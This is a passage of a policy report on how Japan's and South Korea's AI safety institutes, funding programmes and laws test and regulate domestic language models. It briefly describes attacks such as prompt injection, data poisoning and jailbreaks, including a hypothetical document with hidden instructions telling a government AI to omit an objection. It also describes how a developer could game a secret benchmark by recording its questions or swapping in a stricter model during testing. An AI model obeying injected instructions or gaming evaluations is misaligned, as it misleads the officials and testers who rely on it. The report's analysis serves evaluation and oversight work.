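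This probably makes the programme more attractive to companies that depend on selling their models, but it also makes outside testing harder. If fewer Japanese developers publish their weights, J-AISI could have easier access to Chinese models than to the models subsidised by the ministry that oversees it.

### Paying for safety as a product

GENIAC supports safety work in the form of products that companies can develop and sell. PR Times' *Elith Selected for Japan's GENIAC Program to Develop Financial AI Guardrail Model 'FinGuard'* (2026) describes one of the 16 projects in the fourth cycle. Elith is building FinGuard, a guardrail model that will check requests to another AI system and the system's answers in real time. It will work in Japanese for banks and other financial businesses. In the third cycle, the company NABLAS received support for fact-checking agents.

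Such tools could prevent harm, particularly in a business where a wrong answer may cost a customer money. But they protect only the services that use them. Other recipients have no obligation to install FinGuard, and anyone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave it out.

METI and NEDO have also held a contest, GENIAC-PRIZE, with about 800 million yen in prize money. One of its themes was finding and reducing risks in generative AI. The top three entries in this theme were to receive 70 million, 50 million and 30 million yen, according to NEDO's *GENIAC-PRIZE*. The first prize for safety was larger than the one for agents that help factories or call centres (50 million yen), but smaller than the one for speeding up patent examination (100 million yen).

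Entrants had to propose both a risk to address and a way to address it. According to Tsuruoka's (2025) slides for an AI safety symposium, the judges would consider whether the evaluation method was valid and whether others could benefit from it. Checking validity is a good rule because a developer can easily claim to have reduced a risk if it also invents a flattering way to measure it. The contest could produce tests that J-AISI or GENIAC's recipients later use.

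The contest did not test the models that GENIAC had funded. In its rules for the safety theme, NEDO mentions J-AISI among the government's other efforts and says it works with foreign partners on evaluation methods that countries can share. The rules describe no role for J-AISI in choosing the winners.

In 2026 METI announced another contest, GENIAC-PRIZE 2026. The announcement described the purpose this time as putting AI to wider use and finding people who can lead that work.

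### The trillion-yen plan

In December 2025, the government was reported to be planning a domestic model project worth about 1 trillion yen over five years. That would average 200 billion yen a year, about 20 times the budget of GENIAC's fourth cycle.

METI's notice to GENIAC applicants that month probably refers to the same plan. It describes an upcoming project to develop a multimodal foundation model for robots and what METI calls physical AI, meaning AI that controls machines in the real world. The ministry wanted the project to strengthen manufacturing, where it thinks Japan already has an advantage, and to help cut carbon emissions. It had not yet called for applications.

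METI has since arranged for other parts of GENIAC to supply this project. Companies that receive grants, normally of up to 1.5 billion yen each, to build industrial datasets may set conditions on who can use the data, but they must give the developer of the large model access. METI also expects companies that build robot models with its support to pass on results. In May 2026 it added nine projects on industrial data and two on robot models. Turing received its fourth grant for one of the robot projects.

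By July 2026, METI was presenting the large model as a separate line of support alongside GENIAC, in slides that the agriculture ministry (MAFF) published. GENIAC, the smaller programme, continues to fund specialised models and data, and the larger one is meant to provide a common base for machines.

This makes Japan's approach more like that of South Korea, which has two parallel programmes. But METI intends its large model to serve factories and robots, not to match the world's best general models, which fits Shiozaki's account of Japan's aims.

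A robot model needs different safety tests from a chatbot. METI requires developers of robot models under GENIAC to try them where they will be used, such as in a factory or on a public road, and to check their performance and the range of conditions they can handle. For self-driving cars, a car maker or a main supplier must lead or join the application. These rules bring in companies with long experience of physical safety, but METI defines the trial as a test of performance and doesn't require an independent tester.

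METI could arrange outside evaluation more simply in the large project than in GENIAC. With one main model, it would not need to design tests for 16 different industries, and the budget could easily pay for the evaluation. METI made access to data a condition before it chose a developer. It could do the same for access by J-AISI, and a company competing for that much money would find it hard to refuse.

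### The trial inside government

The Digital Agency is a customer for domestic models. It chose seven from 15 applications to try out in the internal AI service it provides to ministries, and the planned trial covers about 180,000 officials. The agency also has a role in overseeing J-AISI's host, so it is well placed to ask the institute to examine the models before it uses them.

The agency compares domestic models with foreign ones using blind preference tests against Claude and Amazon's Nova. A person reads answers to the same request without knowing which model wrote them, and picks the better one. This deals with Motif's complaint about famous names, because officials who expect a foreign model to be better can't choose it by brand.

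Measuring preference makes sense for an office tool, because an official who dislikes a model's Japanese will stop using it, however well it does on mathematics. The test would also give better evidence about the agency's argument from language than a school-style exam would. If officials preferred Claude's Japanese without knowing which model wrote it, the case for domestic models would have to rest more on control of supply.

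But people can prefer a wrong answer. Readers may choose a fluent summary of a regulation over a clumsy one even if the fluent one leaves out an exception, unless they already know the regulation or take the time to check. Preference tests also tend to miss rare failures. If a model revealed something confidential once in every 10,000 requests, a few hundred comparisons would probably not detect it, but it would happen about 18 times a day if all 180,000 officials made one request daily.

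Government use also creates risks that a preference ranking of ordinary answers is not designed to find. Someone could send a ministry a document containing hidden instructions for the AI system that will summarise it, such as to leave out an objection. A user might also try to get the model to reveal material from another department. To judge how well the seven models hold up against these risks, outsiders would need to know what safety tests the agency required before the trial, who carried them out and how each model did.

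The agency has more influence over safety here than METI has through GENIAC's present rules, because it needs no new law to withhold a model from officials until the developer fixes a fault. A company that wants the government as a customer also has good reason to let J-AISI test the exact version that officials will use, even if it would never publish that version's weights.

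## The Japan AI Safety Institute: guides, tools and plans for testing

Testing models for the Digital Agency would be a change for J-AISI, which has spent most of its time helping companies test their own AI systems. In slides about its work with industry, J-AISI describes its task so far as mainly "making the ruler" and says it must now use the ruler to evaluate AI. It planned to start building a test environment in earnest in fiscal 2026, which began in April.

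### Thirty people and twelve ministries

The institute opened only about a month and a half after the prime minister announced it, Kenji Hiramoto, then its secretary general, said in マイナビニュース's *日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI* (2026). In March 2026, its secretariat at IPA had six teams, for strategy, guides, technology, security, standards, and trials with companies.

J-AISI put its staff that month at about 30, full-time and part-time. Hiramoto had said that roughly 20 staff were full-time and ten also had other jobs. For comparison, J-AISI cites about 200 people at the British institute and about 60 each at the American one, CAISI, and the European Union's AI Office. The Korean lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon gave a lower figure for CAISI, 34, which probably leaves out some of the people J-AISI counted.

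Many bodies influence what these 30 people do. A steering committee under the institute's director assesses individual projects and sits below the Cabinet Office's council. The council's members include the police and ministries as varied as defence and agriculture. This range helps when J-AISI writes guidance for hospitals or factories, but METI's seat on the council could make it harder to publish a bad result for a domestic model.

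The director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Holdings, according to J-AISI (2026). An insurer mainly uses AI, so this job is a milder conflict of interest than one with a model developer would be. Still, she would have to defend a bad test result against a ministry or a large company while having a second employer to consider.

J-AISI also relies on five partner organisations: IPA (its host), NICT, the research institutes RIKEN and AIST, and the National Institute of Informatics (NII). J-AISI's *AISIパートナーシップにおけるAIの安全性に係る取組の紹介* (2025) lists 20 of their projects. NII's six include building safety datasets, having people grade models' answers on a large scale, and automatically testing open systems that work in Japanese. NII also works on automated red teaming with attacks that span several turns of a conversation.

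J-AISI's partners therefore have some of Japan's experience in testing models. The next large test system may also come from one of them. NICT, Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet aim to have their platform for continuous safety tests running in the fiscal year that starts in April 2027, as 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026) reports.

### The two guides

J-AISI wrote its Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety for people who develop AI systems or provide them to others. The guide builds on J-AISI's earlier comparison of Japan's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business with the American government's framework for managing AI risk. J-AISI checked how the two documents defined seven terms and used them in context, and found no large differences. The guide contains ten perspectives, examples of risks and test items, and advice on who should test a system, when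 and how.

J-AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) gives a desired state for each perspective. The table paraphrases them.

| Perspective | Desired state |
|---|---|
| Toxic output | The system controls offensive language and information about terrorism and crime |
| Misinformation and manipulation | A mechanism checks facts in the output, and users make their own decisions |
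| Fairness and inclusion | The output is free of harmful bias and easy for everyone to understand |
| High-risk and unintended use | People stay safe even if someone uses the system for a risky or unplanned purpose |
| Privacy | The system protects personal data according to how sensitive it is |
| Security | Attackers can't extract secrets, alter the system or shut it down |
| Explainability | People can check the grounds for an answer, as far as is technically reasonable |
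| Robustness | Output stays stable when the input is hostile, garbled or wrong |
| Data quality | The data is in good order and its history is on record |
| Verifiability | People can check the system at every stage, from training to use |

This idea of safety covers much more than harmful answers. A company could fail on data quality even if its model has never produced a dangerous answer. The wider scope is useful to a business that wants to know whether a product is fit to sell.

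The table is weaker on dangerous capabilities. The entry on toxic output covers information about terrorism, and the one on unintended use covers misuse, but none of the desired states concerns how much a model could add to what a skilled attacker can already do.

The guide also covers whole systems. A bank's chatbot consists of a language model, the bank's instructions, a store of documents and perhaps a filter such as FinGuard. If the chatbot refuses to explain how to commit fraud, the filter may be the reason, and another company using the same model without the filter could get a different result. A good score for the chatbot is therefore weak evidence about the foundation model inside it.

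J-AISI's second main document, the Guide to Red Teaming Methodology, covers who should be on the team, when to attack, how to plan and carry out the attack, and how to draw up improvements afterwards. J-AISI tried the method on a prototype AI system and in March 2025 added detailed procedures and reports from that trial, so that companies with no experience can copy them.

A companion document describes known attacks. *AISIの活動紹介* (村上, May 2026), a set of slides, shows 11 kinds and where each one strikes. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker plants bad examples in the training data. In prompt injection, the attacker slips instructions into the text that the system reads. A sponge attack uses input that makes the system waste computing power. A tester who only types questions into a chat window could miss poisoned data, so it is sensible to map the attacks before choosing the tests.

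### From a risk to a score

Companies that read the guides still had to turn them into test questions, which took specialist knowledge and much trial and error. J-AISI therefore released a free evaluation tool, aisev, in September 2025. J-AISI reused open-source software, such as the British institute's Inspect, to run standard question sets automatically, and focused its own work on automatic and manual tests based on the ten perspectives.

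Under the guide's verifiability perspective, the desired state is that people can check the system at every stage. In the prototype of aisev, J-AISI turned this into a test question that a company can answer from its files: has someone prepared a system card? This document describes what a system does, its limits and how its developer tested it. Under data quality, a sample item is whether the company properly manages the record of where its data came from.

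These questions are easy to ask, and a company that can't answer them has a problem. But the answers depend on the company's own account. A company with only a thin, two-page system card could still answer yes, and two assessors could easily disagree about what "properly" means.

Harmful output needs a different kind of test, in which the tool asks the system questions and the replies have to be graded. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives safe replies to 97 out of 100 questions about crime. J-AISI has not set a threshold, so the bank has to decide whether 97 is good enough. The content of the three unsafe replies also matters, because workable plans for defrauding pensioners ought to stop the launch, while rude answers would only be a nuisance.

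Companies have complained about the lack of a threshold. J-AISI's task force on aisev found that staff often lack the confidence to decide without one, which can delay or prevent the adoption of generative AI. The task force suggested a required minimum plus recommended levels for different risks, which seems right. A single threshold for every use would be a mistake because a children's tutor needs a stricter standard than a tool that drafts code for professionals.

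### The companies that run the tests

J-AISI distributes aisev for free, and companies run it on their own systems. J-AISI used the tool in its working groups with industry, but its status report for fiscal 2025 doesn't include the number of companies that have adopted it. Companies don't have to send J-AISI their results, so a domestic developer could have a full set of aisev scores for its model that nobody outside the company has seen.

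J-AISI set up the task force in October 2025. Its members include several of the companies that build Japan's own models: NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Preferred Networks and the SoftBank group's SB Intuitions. The other members are Microsoft, two more NTT companies, the consultancy Nomura Research Institute and the smaller AI firms Citadel AI and Ridge-i. The members discuss matters as equals, with no lead company, and J-AISI runs the secretariat with Mitsubishi Research Institute.

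Members tried aisev and reported what was wrong with it. J-AISI's summary covers their complaints and requests, but contains no scores and does not identify the systems they used. They wanted:

- more ready-made question sets for particular industries, and material on Japanese concerns such as public morality and risks to different age groups;
- tests of attacks that build up over a long conversation;
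- several AI models to grade the answers, because any one grader has its own biases;
- a way to keep the test questions out of models' training data;
- a display that puts the most serious failures first.

They also considered white-box testing, in which the tester examines a model's internal workings as well as its replies, but judged it difficult and expensive. It would need more cooperation from developers than J-AISI has so far had to ask for, and a company that rents a closed model from abroad couldn't do it at all.

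Members also said that the return on safety work is hard to measure, so the people who want to use AI and the people who manage risk argue over the budget. In interviews, four outside experts, most of whom work on law, suggested one benefit. They thought a company should be able to use the results of its safety checks as evidence that it had taken reasonable care if, for example, its chatbot harmed a customer.

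That would give companies a selfish reason to test, which is usually more dependable than goodwill. It could also tempt them to run the easiest set of questions and keep the certificate as evidence. To prevent this, J-AISI would have to say which tests count as reasonable care for which uses, which would require the threshold it hasn't set.

Developers help improve aisev, which raises a weaker form of the concern about Kakao's part in AssurAI, that companies might make the test too easy. They have little to gain from doing so with aisev, because they use it mainly to find their own faults and nobody ranks them by the results. The concern would grow if J-AISI used aisev to judge the members' models in public.

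J-AISI also works with more than 30 organisations in four groups, on healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking a product against a standard). The healthcare work led to a separate guide to evaluation perspectives in April 2026. This approach suits the specialised models that GENIAC supports, since J-AISI has too few staff to know every field.

The conformity group is working on how to certify software. Hiramoto pointed out that a traditional product stays as safe as it was on the day of sale, while software changes with each update. J-AISI would like to combine an inspection of the product with an audit of how the company manages updates. Without the audit, a certificate for a model that its developer retrains every few months would soon be out of date.

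### A benchmark that developers can't study in advance

J-AISI's most promising project for testing domestic models is the shared benchmark, JAI-Trust, which it launched in October 2025. Sekine, the deputy executive director, set out the plan in slides that AIST (2025) published. The draft had eight main categories:

- general safety, with subdivisions for discrimination, risks from talking to an AI, leaks of information, criminal or unethical use, and false information;
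- risks in particular fields, such as healthcare, law and government;
- jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards;
- security;
- agents;
- models that handle images or sound;
- robotics;
- the platform on which the tests will run.

Each category has its own subcommittee with one to three leaders. The participants are unpaid volunteers, many from companies. NII paid for the first year's data and tools, and J-AISI was to take over from fiscal 2026. The subcommittees planned to discuss their designs until the end of 2025, compare them at a general meeting in January and produce sample questions by March.

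Sekine plans to publish training data and keep the evaluation data secret. That would give the benchmark a protection that AssurAI and aisev lack, because their questions are public.

Secrecy depends on how the test reaches the model. In slides on the platform, J-AISI compares four arrangements:

- The developer downloads the questions and runs them itself. The method is open to inspection, but the questions can end up in training data and nobody collects the results.
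- The developer uploads its model to an evaluation server. Comparing models becomes easy, but the server carries a heavy load and can't take every model.
- The developer runs the model on its own server, and the evaluation server connects to it. The organisers control the process, and the developer has more to set up and manage.
- The developer runs a small program that fetches questions from the evaluation server and returns the model's answers. The organisers can collect the results and keep the benchmark data private, but it is harder to make the method transparent.

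The last arrangement does not keep the questions fully private, because each one passes through the developer's own computer on its way to the model. A developer could record the questions and train on them before the next test. It could also substitute a stricter model or add an extra filter during the test. Uploading the model avoids both problems. A company might refuse to hand over its weights, but METI could ask for them when it pays for a model, and if the weights are already published, the developer does not need to upload anything.

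Murakami calls the benchmark the foundation for J-AISI's own evaluation environment, so how soon the institute can test models properly depends heavily on unpaid volunteers. They bring knowledge that J-AISI couldn't afford to hire, but their employers' work comes first. Subjects that interest companies will probably progress faster than, say, biological weapons, which aren't a separate category in the draft.

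### LLM-jp, a model close to the institute

NII has made its own language model, LLM-jp, safer through extra training. Slides from September 2025 that AIST also published describe how NII trained a version with 172 billion parameters. NII used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, with examples from a safety dataset called AnswerCarefully, apparently repeated 16 times. It also used about 68,000 artificial examples for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies.

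After NII added 900 safety examples to the training data for an earlier version of the model, someone asked it for a very brutal way to kill a person. The model apologised and replied that it could not describe harmful or dangerous acts.

According to the slides, the 172-billion-parameter model became far safer than an Anthropic model and GPT-3.5. In related work, NII had compared 12 models, and the Anthropic one was Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024. Both foreign models were old by September 2025. NII was also judging its own model, which Sekine himself considers difficult or insincere for a developer to do. If the test questions resembled those in AnswerCarefully, the training would have given LLM-jp a further advantage. The result is a good sign that the method works, but it is weak evidence that LLM-jp is safer than the other two models.

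NII did this research, so it doesn't count as a J-AISI evaluation. But LLM-jp would be a good first domestic model for J-AISI to test. NII has since released LLM-jp-4 in two main sizes, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and published the training data and recipe along with the weights. The larger model scored 7.82 on a Japanese conversation benchmark, compared with 7.29 for GPT-4o. The benchmark measures capability, and GPT-4o is another old model to compare against, but the score suggests that people might use the model.

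J-AISI could download LLM-jp-4 for testing immediately. Because the training data is public, testers could also search it for their test questions, which they can't do with most models. J-AISI should use outside graders, since NII is a J-AISI partner and helped to start the benchmark. Even if the model did badly, a published result would be more useful than another guide because it would show other Japanese developers what a test involves before their own models were tested.

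### No domestic model so far

J-AISI's status report for fiscal 2025 does not list an evaluation of any named domestic model. Its shorter account for the ministries for the same year, *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*, lists guides, the evaluation tool, working groups, the benchmark project and international work, but no such evaluation. The institute's catalogue of publications for the months up to spring 2026 does not list one either.

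The test of GLM-5.3 in October 2026 changed this, but only for a foreign model. By December, no J-AISI evaluation of a named Japanese model was publicly known, so customers had no J-AISI scores to help them choose between Japanese models. The institute may have tested one privately, as the Korean AISI often does, and a company that agreed to a confidential test might not mention it either.

Starting with GLM-5.3 was reasonable because a capable open-weight model that writes attack code is a more urgent risk than most GENIAC projects, and an attacker anywhere can download it. It was also the easier choice politically, since no ministry on J-AISI's council had paid for the model. Testing a model from NTT or Preferred Networks would show whether the institute can publish a poor result for a company on its own task force.

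### What holds the institute back

J-AISI attributes its difficulties partly to a shortage of AI specialists in Japan and abroad, and to limits on government pay that make it harder to compete for them. It also cites its structure as a virtual organisation. Its staff and partners come from bodies with different rules and computer systems for handling information, and several layers of governance slow its decisions.

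The different information rules matter more for testing than they did for writing guides, which are published anyway. A developer that hands over an unreleased model will want to know exactly who can access it, and won't be reassured to hear that several organisations with different rules can.

In December 2025, a subcommittee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party took up these complaints and called for an institute able to carry out technical evaluations of models, according to the Cabinet Office paper *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*. The subcommittee wanted the staff to grow from 30 to 60 as a start, and the institute to be able to hire experts at salaries above civil-service levels. Every ministry would lend staff to J-AISI, and those that deal with digital policy would lend several people.

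On 19 December, Prime Minister Takaichi told two ministers to aim for a staff of 200 at the institute, on a par with Britain. Four days later the cabinet adopted its first AI Basic Plan, in which it promised to roughly double the staff immediately and listed technical evaluation of models among the institute's tasks.

Higher pay directly addresses the problem J-AISI describes. Borrowing officials from ministries would fill posts faster, and the officials would take what they learn back with them, which is why the subcommittee suggested it. But few of them will know how to make a model attack a simulated network. If most of the next 30 people come from ministries, the staff could double with almost no increase in the number who can run a difficult test.

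The subcommittee also wanted the Cabinet Office to share responsibility for J-AISI with the existing ministries, and wanted both the Cabinet Office and METI to fund the institute regularly. Steady funding would help the institute plan, and METI's influence would shrink a little. But the institute already finds its governance too layered, and the change would add another supervisor.

### Progress by December 2026

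In May 2026, Murakami still described the growth to 60 as a plan. In September, Lee's office in Seoul put J-AISI's staff at 31. The two counts may not cover the same people, but the institute appears to have barely grown in the nine months after the cabinet promised to double its staff immediately. If Lee's budget figures are right, J-AISI has about nine times as much money as the Korean AISI, so it lacks people more than money, which fits what it says about pay.

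J-AISI's structure has changed faster than its headcount. Its organisation chart of 1 July shows three teams (strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security) instead of the earlier six. None of the old teams had "evaluation" in its name, although the technology team did some technical verification. The new chart alone is little proof that the institute's work has changed, but the GLM-5.3 results followed four months later.

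Also in July, the cabinet revised the Basic Plan after only half a year because technology such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos was moving fast. It again promised to strengthen J-AISI substantially, this time through closer work with foreign agencies and developers, according to Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*. In her May slides, Murakami had already cited Mythos as a reason for Japan to test such models' cyber abilities, and noted that the British institute was doing so.

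In March, J-AISI planned third-party testing, in which neither the developer nor the customer runs the test. The GLM-5.3 evaluation shows that J-AISI can now do some of this testing for one kind of risk, but it doesn't show that the test environment is finished or that a Japanese company could have J-AISI test its model.

### Is guidance enough?

Hiramoto favors guidance because J-AISI can revise it whenever it needs to, whereas laws and regulations take years. New AI technology appears every few months, so a rule written for today's chatbots could be out of date before it took effect. He also thinks evaluation helps both developers, who want to innovate without worry, and customers, who want to pick out products they can trust.

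This argument is persuasive for most business uses. A chatbot's risk depends heavily on where a company uses it, and the company knows its customers better than J-AISI does. J-AISI couldn't test every system in Japan with thirty people, or even with sixty. A good free tool used by a few hundred companies might prevent more harm than a handful of expert evaluations, but it is unclear whether that many companies use J-AISI's tool.

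The case for voluntary testing is much weaker for foundation models. A bank has good reason to stop its chatbot giving bad advice, because its own customers would suffer and complain. It has little reason to find out whether the underlying model could help a stranger break into a power company, and probably nobody on its staff could do the test. The developer could, but most victims of such an attack would not be its customers. Voluntary testing works best when whoever pays for the test also benefits from it, and here neither the bank nor the developer would benefit much.

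J-AISI's aims also give it a reason to favour guidance. In her slides, Murakami describes the institute's purpose as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. She wants to use soft law, meaning guidance that companies follow voluntarily, to remove barriers to adoption. Trustworthy products help adoption, so the goals of safety and adoption are often compatible. They conflict when a test finds that a popular domestic model is dangerous, but J-AISI has not yet had to choose between them in public.

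Murakami argues for more than guidance. In what she calls the Japan model, companies and the government build benchmarks together, and the government keeps enough expertise to evaluate AI itself and to help draft binding rules if they become necessary. This division of labour is sensible because it leaves ordinary products to the companies and the hardest tests to the state. But by the end of 2026, the government's part consisted mostly of plans and one published test.

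The government may legislate before J-AISI has thresholds in place. On 11 November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group put forward a draft that would require companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of performance to take safety measures, 日本時事新聞 reported. If the draft becomes law, somebody will have to decide which models exceed that level and which measures are enough, so J-AISI's lack of thresholds will be a legal problem as well as a practical one.

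## Laws and agreements that give the institutes access to models

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the kind of law that the Japanese working group drafted in November 2026. It places safety duties on developers of very powerful models. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that officials called these duties a world first. Japan's AI law, passed in 2025, imposes no such duties. Neither law gives the country's safety institute a right to examine a model, so both institutes need the developer's consent unless the weights are public.

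### What the AI Basic Act does for the Korean AISI

The Korean AISI opened two months before the Act became law. Article 12, which the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists under the heading "AI Safety Institute", gave the existing institute a legal basis. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, instead describes the Act as establishing the institute.

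Under Article 12, the science minister may run an institute that analyses risks, researches evaluation methods, works with foreign counterparts and supports developers that have safety duties. This legal basis should make the institute harder to close and may help it in budget talks. But Article 12 does not give the institute's staff the power to demand a copy of a company's model.

### Which developers have safety duties

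The duties themselves are in Article 32. They apply only if an AI system meets three conditions, as 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, explains:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations. Each of these is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.
- It uses the most advanced AI technology.
- It could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

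According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the 10²⁶ threshold comes from the ministry's notice on the enforcement decree, the detailed rules that accompany the Act. The government can amend a decree without a vote in the National Assembly, so it could lower the threshold fairly quickly.

A developer that meets all three conditions must look for, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science minister. The developer does this work itself, and these duties do not require it to give the Korean AISI the model.

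In January 2026 the ministry believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the conditions in Article 32. If that is still true, the article does not currently apply to anyone.

The science ministry, which enforces the Act, promised not to investigate or fine companies during a grace period of at least a year. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, an American government guide for exporters, notes an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. The lawyer 이 pointed out that the Act's duties still apply even though the ministry has suspended the penalties. The grace period could end in January 2027, but officials have said they may extend it.

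Even then, the ministry would fine a company only if it ignored an order to correct the problem, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). A team in the Korean competition is due to receive 40 billion won worth of computing in half a year, more than a thousand times as much. The ministry therefore has far more influence over these teams as their funder than as their regulator.

South Korea has less influence over foreign developers. The decree may require a large foreign company with no office in the country to appoint a local representative, for example if it averages a million Korean users a day. The ministry can then contact the company through that representative, but the requirement doesn't give the institute access to the company's models for testing.

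The Act has separate rules for "high-impact" AI, which depend on how someone uses a system and cover areas such as healthcare, hiring and loan decisions. A bank that used a competition model to reject loan applicants might have to manage the risks and provide for human oversight, even though the model's developer was far below the compute threshold. Here too, companies make the initial assessment themselves.

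### Counting the operations

The ministry has also drafted a notice on how companies should carry out Article 32. The software industry association BSA (2026) responded in August 2026 with *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서*. According to BSA, the draft counts all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning. A company may leave out computation that did not materially improve the model's performance, but the draft does not define "materially".

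The draft also covers companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose one developer stops training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the 10²⁶ threshold, and another company fine-tunes the model with a further 2 × 10²⁴, which takes the total over it. If the model meets the other conditions and the change counts as substantial, the second company takes on all the duties, including for training that it did not do and can't inspect, and the original developer has none. BSA wants the second company to answer only for the risks that its own changes create.

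BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which would benefit from lighter rules, but the objection is sound because the company that trained a model usually knows the most about how it learned dangerous things.

Companies would also have to report a safety accident within 24 hours of learning about it, describe their first response within seven days of that report and explain the outcome within 15. BSA considers this too short to find a cause. It compares the 24 hours with the rules in the European Union and California, which usually allow up to 15 days for a first report and less in the most serious cases. Requiring only a short first report, with a full one later, would address much of this concern. The reports could help the Korean AISI's testers learn how models fail in use.

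BSA asked the ministry to delay the notice until a study group that the ministry set up in March 2026 has finished reviewing the Act. BSA expects the group to consider whether a compute threshold is still suitable.

### How far below the threshold the Korean models are

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training begins by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

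Only active parameters count because many large models are divided into parts, and each token passes through just a few of them. SK Telecom (2025) announced A.X K1 with 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active. The announcement does not give the number of training tokens. With 10 trillion, a plausible number for a model of this size, the sum is:

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

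That is a fiftieth of the 10²⁶ threshold. SK Telecom would have needed about 500 trillion tokens to reach it, so the conclusion hardly depends on the number of tokens assumed.

The largest model in the competition's second round was LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, with 750 billion parameters. The table's figures for it are based on two assumed numbers of active parameters and, again, an assumed 10 trillion tokens.

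| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Training compute | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | 33 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 2% |
| K-EXAONE 2.0, same active share as A.X K1 | 48 | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| K-EXAONE 2.0, every parameter active | 750 | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 45% |

The last row is an extreme case, and the true figure is probably much closer to the one above it. The formula leaves out data preparation and some later training, which the draft notice would count. These can add a lot of compute, but they would have to multiply A.X K1's total by fifty to reach the threshold.

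The number of chips gives a rough estimate of training compute. An Nvidia B200 can perform a little over 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision that developers often use for training, and in practice they might get 40 percent of that. At this rate, 1,000 B200s running for six months would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a seventh of the 10²⁶ threshold. Lower precision or a team's own chips would raise the total, but a team relying on the ministry's chips would struggle to reach the threshold in one round.

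The planned frontier project could produce the first Korean model above the threshold. Its 10,000 Vera Rubin chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over four months, even if they were no faster than B200s. If the government takes its planned stake, the science ministry would be enforcing Article 32 against a partly state-owned company.

### Are these models too weak to need testing?

One could conclude from these figures that state testing of the current Korean models would be a waste of effort. The models used a small fraction of the compute that counts as a warning sign under the law, and they trail the world's best on general benchmarks. Anyone who wants help with a cyberattack can already download a stronger Chinese model for free, so a Korean model's skill at writing attack code hardly matters if it gives attackers nothing new.

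The point about Chinese models is the strongest part of this argument, and it is a good reason not to give every Korean model the longest and most expensive tests. The compute figures are weaker evidence because the amount of computation used to train a model is only loosely related to what the model can do. Developers can build a more capable model with the same amount of computation by using better data or by training it on a stronger model's answers.

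The competition produced some evidence of this. Motif 3 has fewer than half as many parameters as K-EXAONE 2.0 but scored about 50 percent higher on the Artificial Analysis index. LG also later reported large gains from eight weeks of further training, which a regulator who looked only at total compute could easily miss.

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) criticises the Act's compute threshold as blunt and calls for oversight based on performance. ITIF, a Washington think tank, wants fewer burdens on companies, but its criticism supports more testing because a regulator can't base oversight on performance without measuring it. Compute is still useful as a first filter because a developer knows the approximate figure months before it has a finished model to test.

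Waiting until models become stronger is also a problem because some developers release their weights openly. LG has released K-EXAONE 2.0 this way, and SK Telecom planned to do the same with A.X K1. If testers find a serious fault in a closed model, the developer can fix it for every user or shut the service down, but it can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded. Those people can also retrain the model, so a test on release day may underestimate what it will eventually do.

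The useful time to test open models is therefore before release. But in August 2026 the White House and the large developers discussed leaving open-weight models out of a planned scheme for pre-release testing, Money Today reported. If South Korea copied that exemption, the exemption would cover many of the models that its own government pays for.

Weak models can also cause ordinary harm. A model weaker than Claude can write a convincing message for a rental fraud, and one that writes natural Korean may be better suited to this than a stronger foreign model. Testing the three models left in the competition for harmful answers and basic dangerous capabilities before release would take a small team days or weeks.

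### No channel for testing before release

In August 2026 the science ministry confirmed to Money Today that South Korea had no legal or institutional way for the state to receive and inspect a model before release. All 42 models that the Korean AISI had examined by then were already public. By contrast, five large developers take part in pre-release testing by the American institute, CAISI, and OpenAI has given the British institute a model before launch. The ministry did not answer when the newspaper asked whether it would introduce an American-style system.

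A Korean developer can still volunteer its model for testing, since no law forbids it. But without an established procedure, each company has to negotiate how long the testers may keep the model, who may see it and what happens if they find a fault shortly before launch, and a company in a hurry can avoid these negotiations by not requesting a test.

Lawmakers proposed nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The most relevant bill, from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. This power could cover models below the compute threshold, which would address part of the problem described above. Officials would still need a way to learn that a model was dangerous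 before designating it.

A bill from Chae Hyun-il of the governing Democratic Party would require a security review before a public body uses AI. This could lead to more testing in practice than Kim's bill, because ministries buy AI regularly and developers would have to pass the review to sell to them. It would not cover a model that a company simply published online. Another Democratic bill, from Kim Hyun, would make companies define in advance what an AI agent may do. In early August, all nine bills were still at an early stage.

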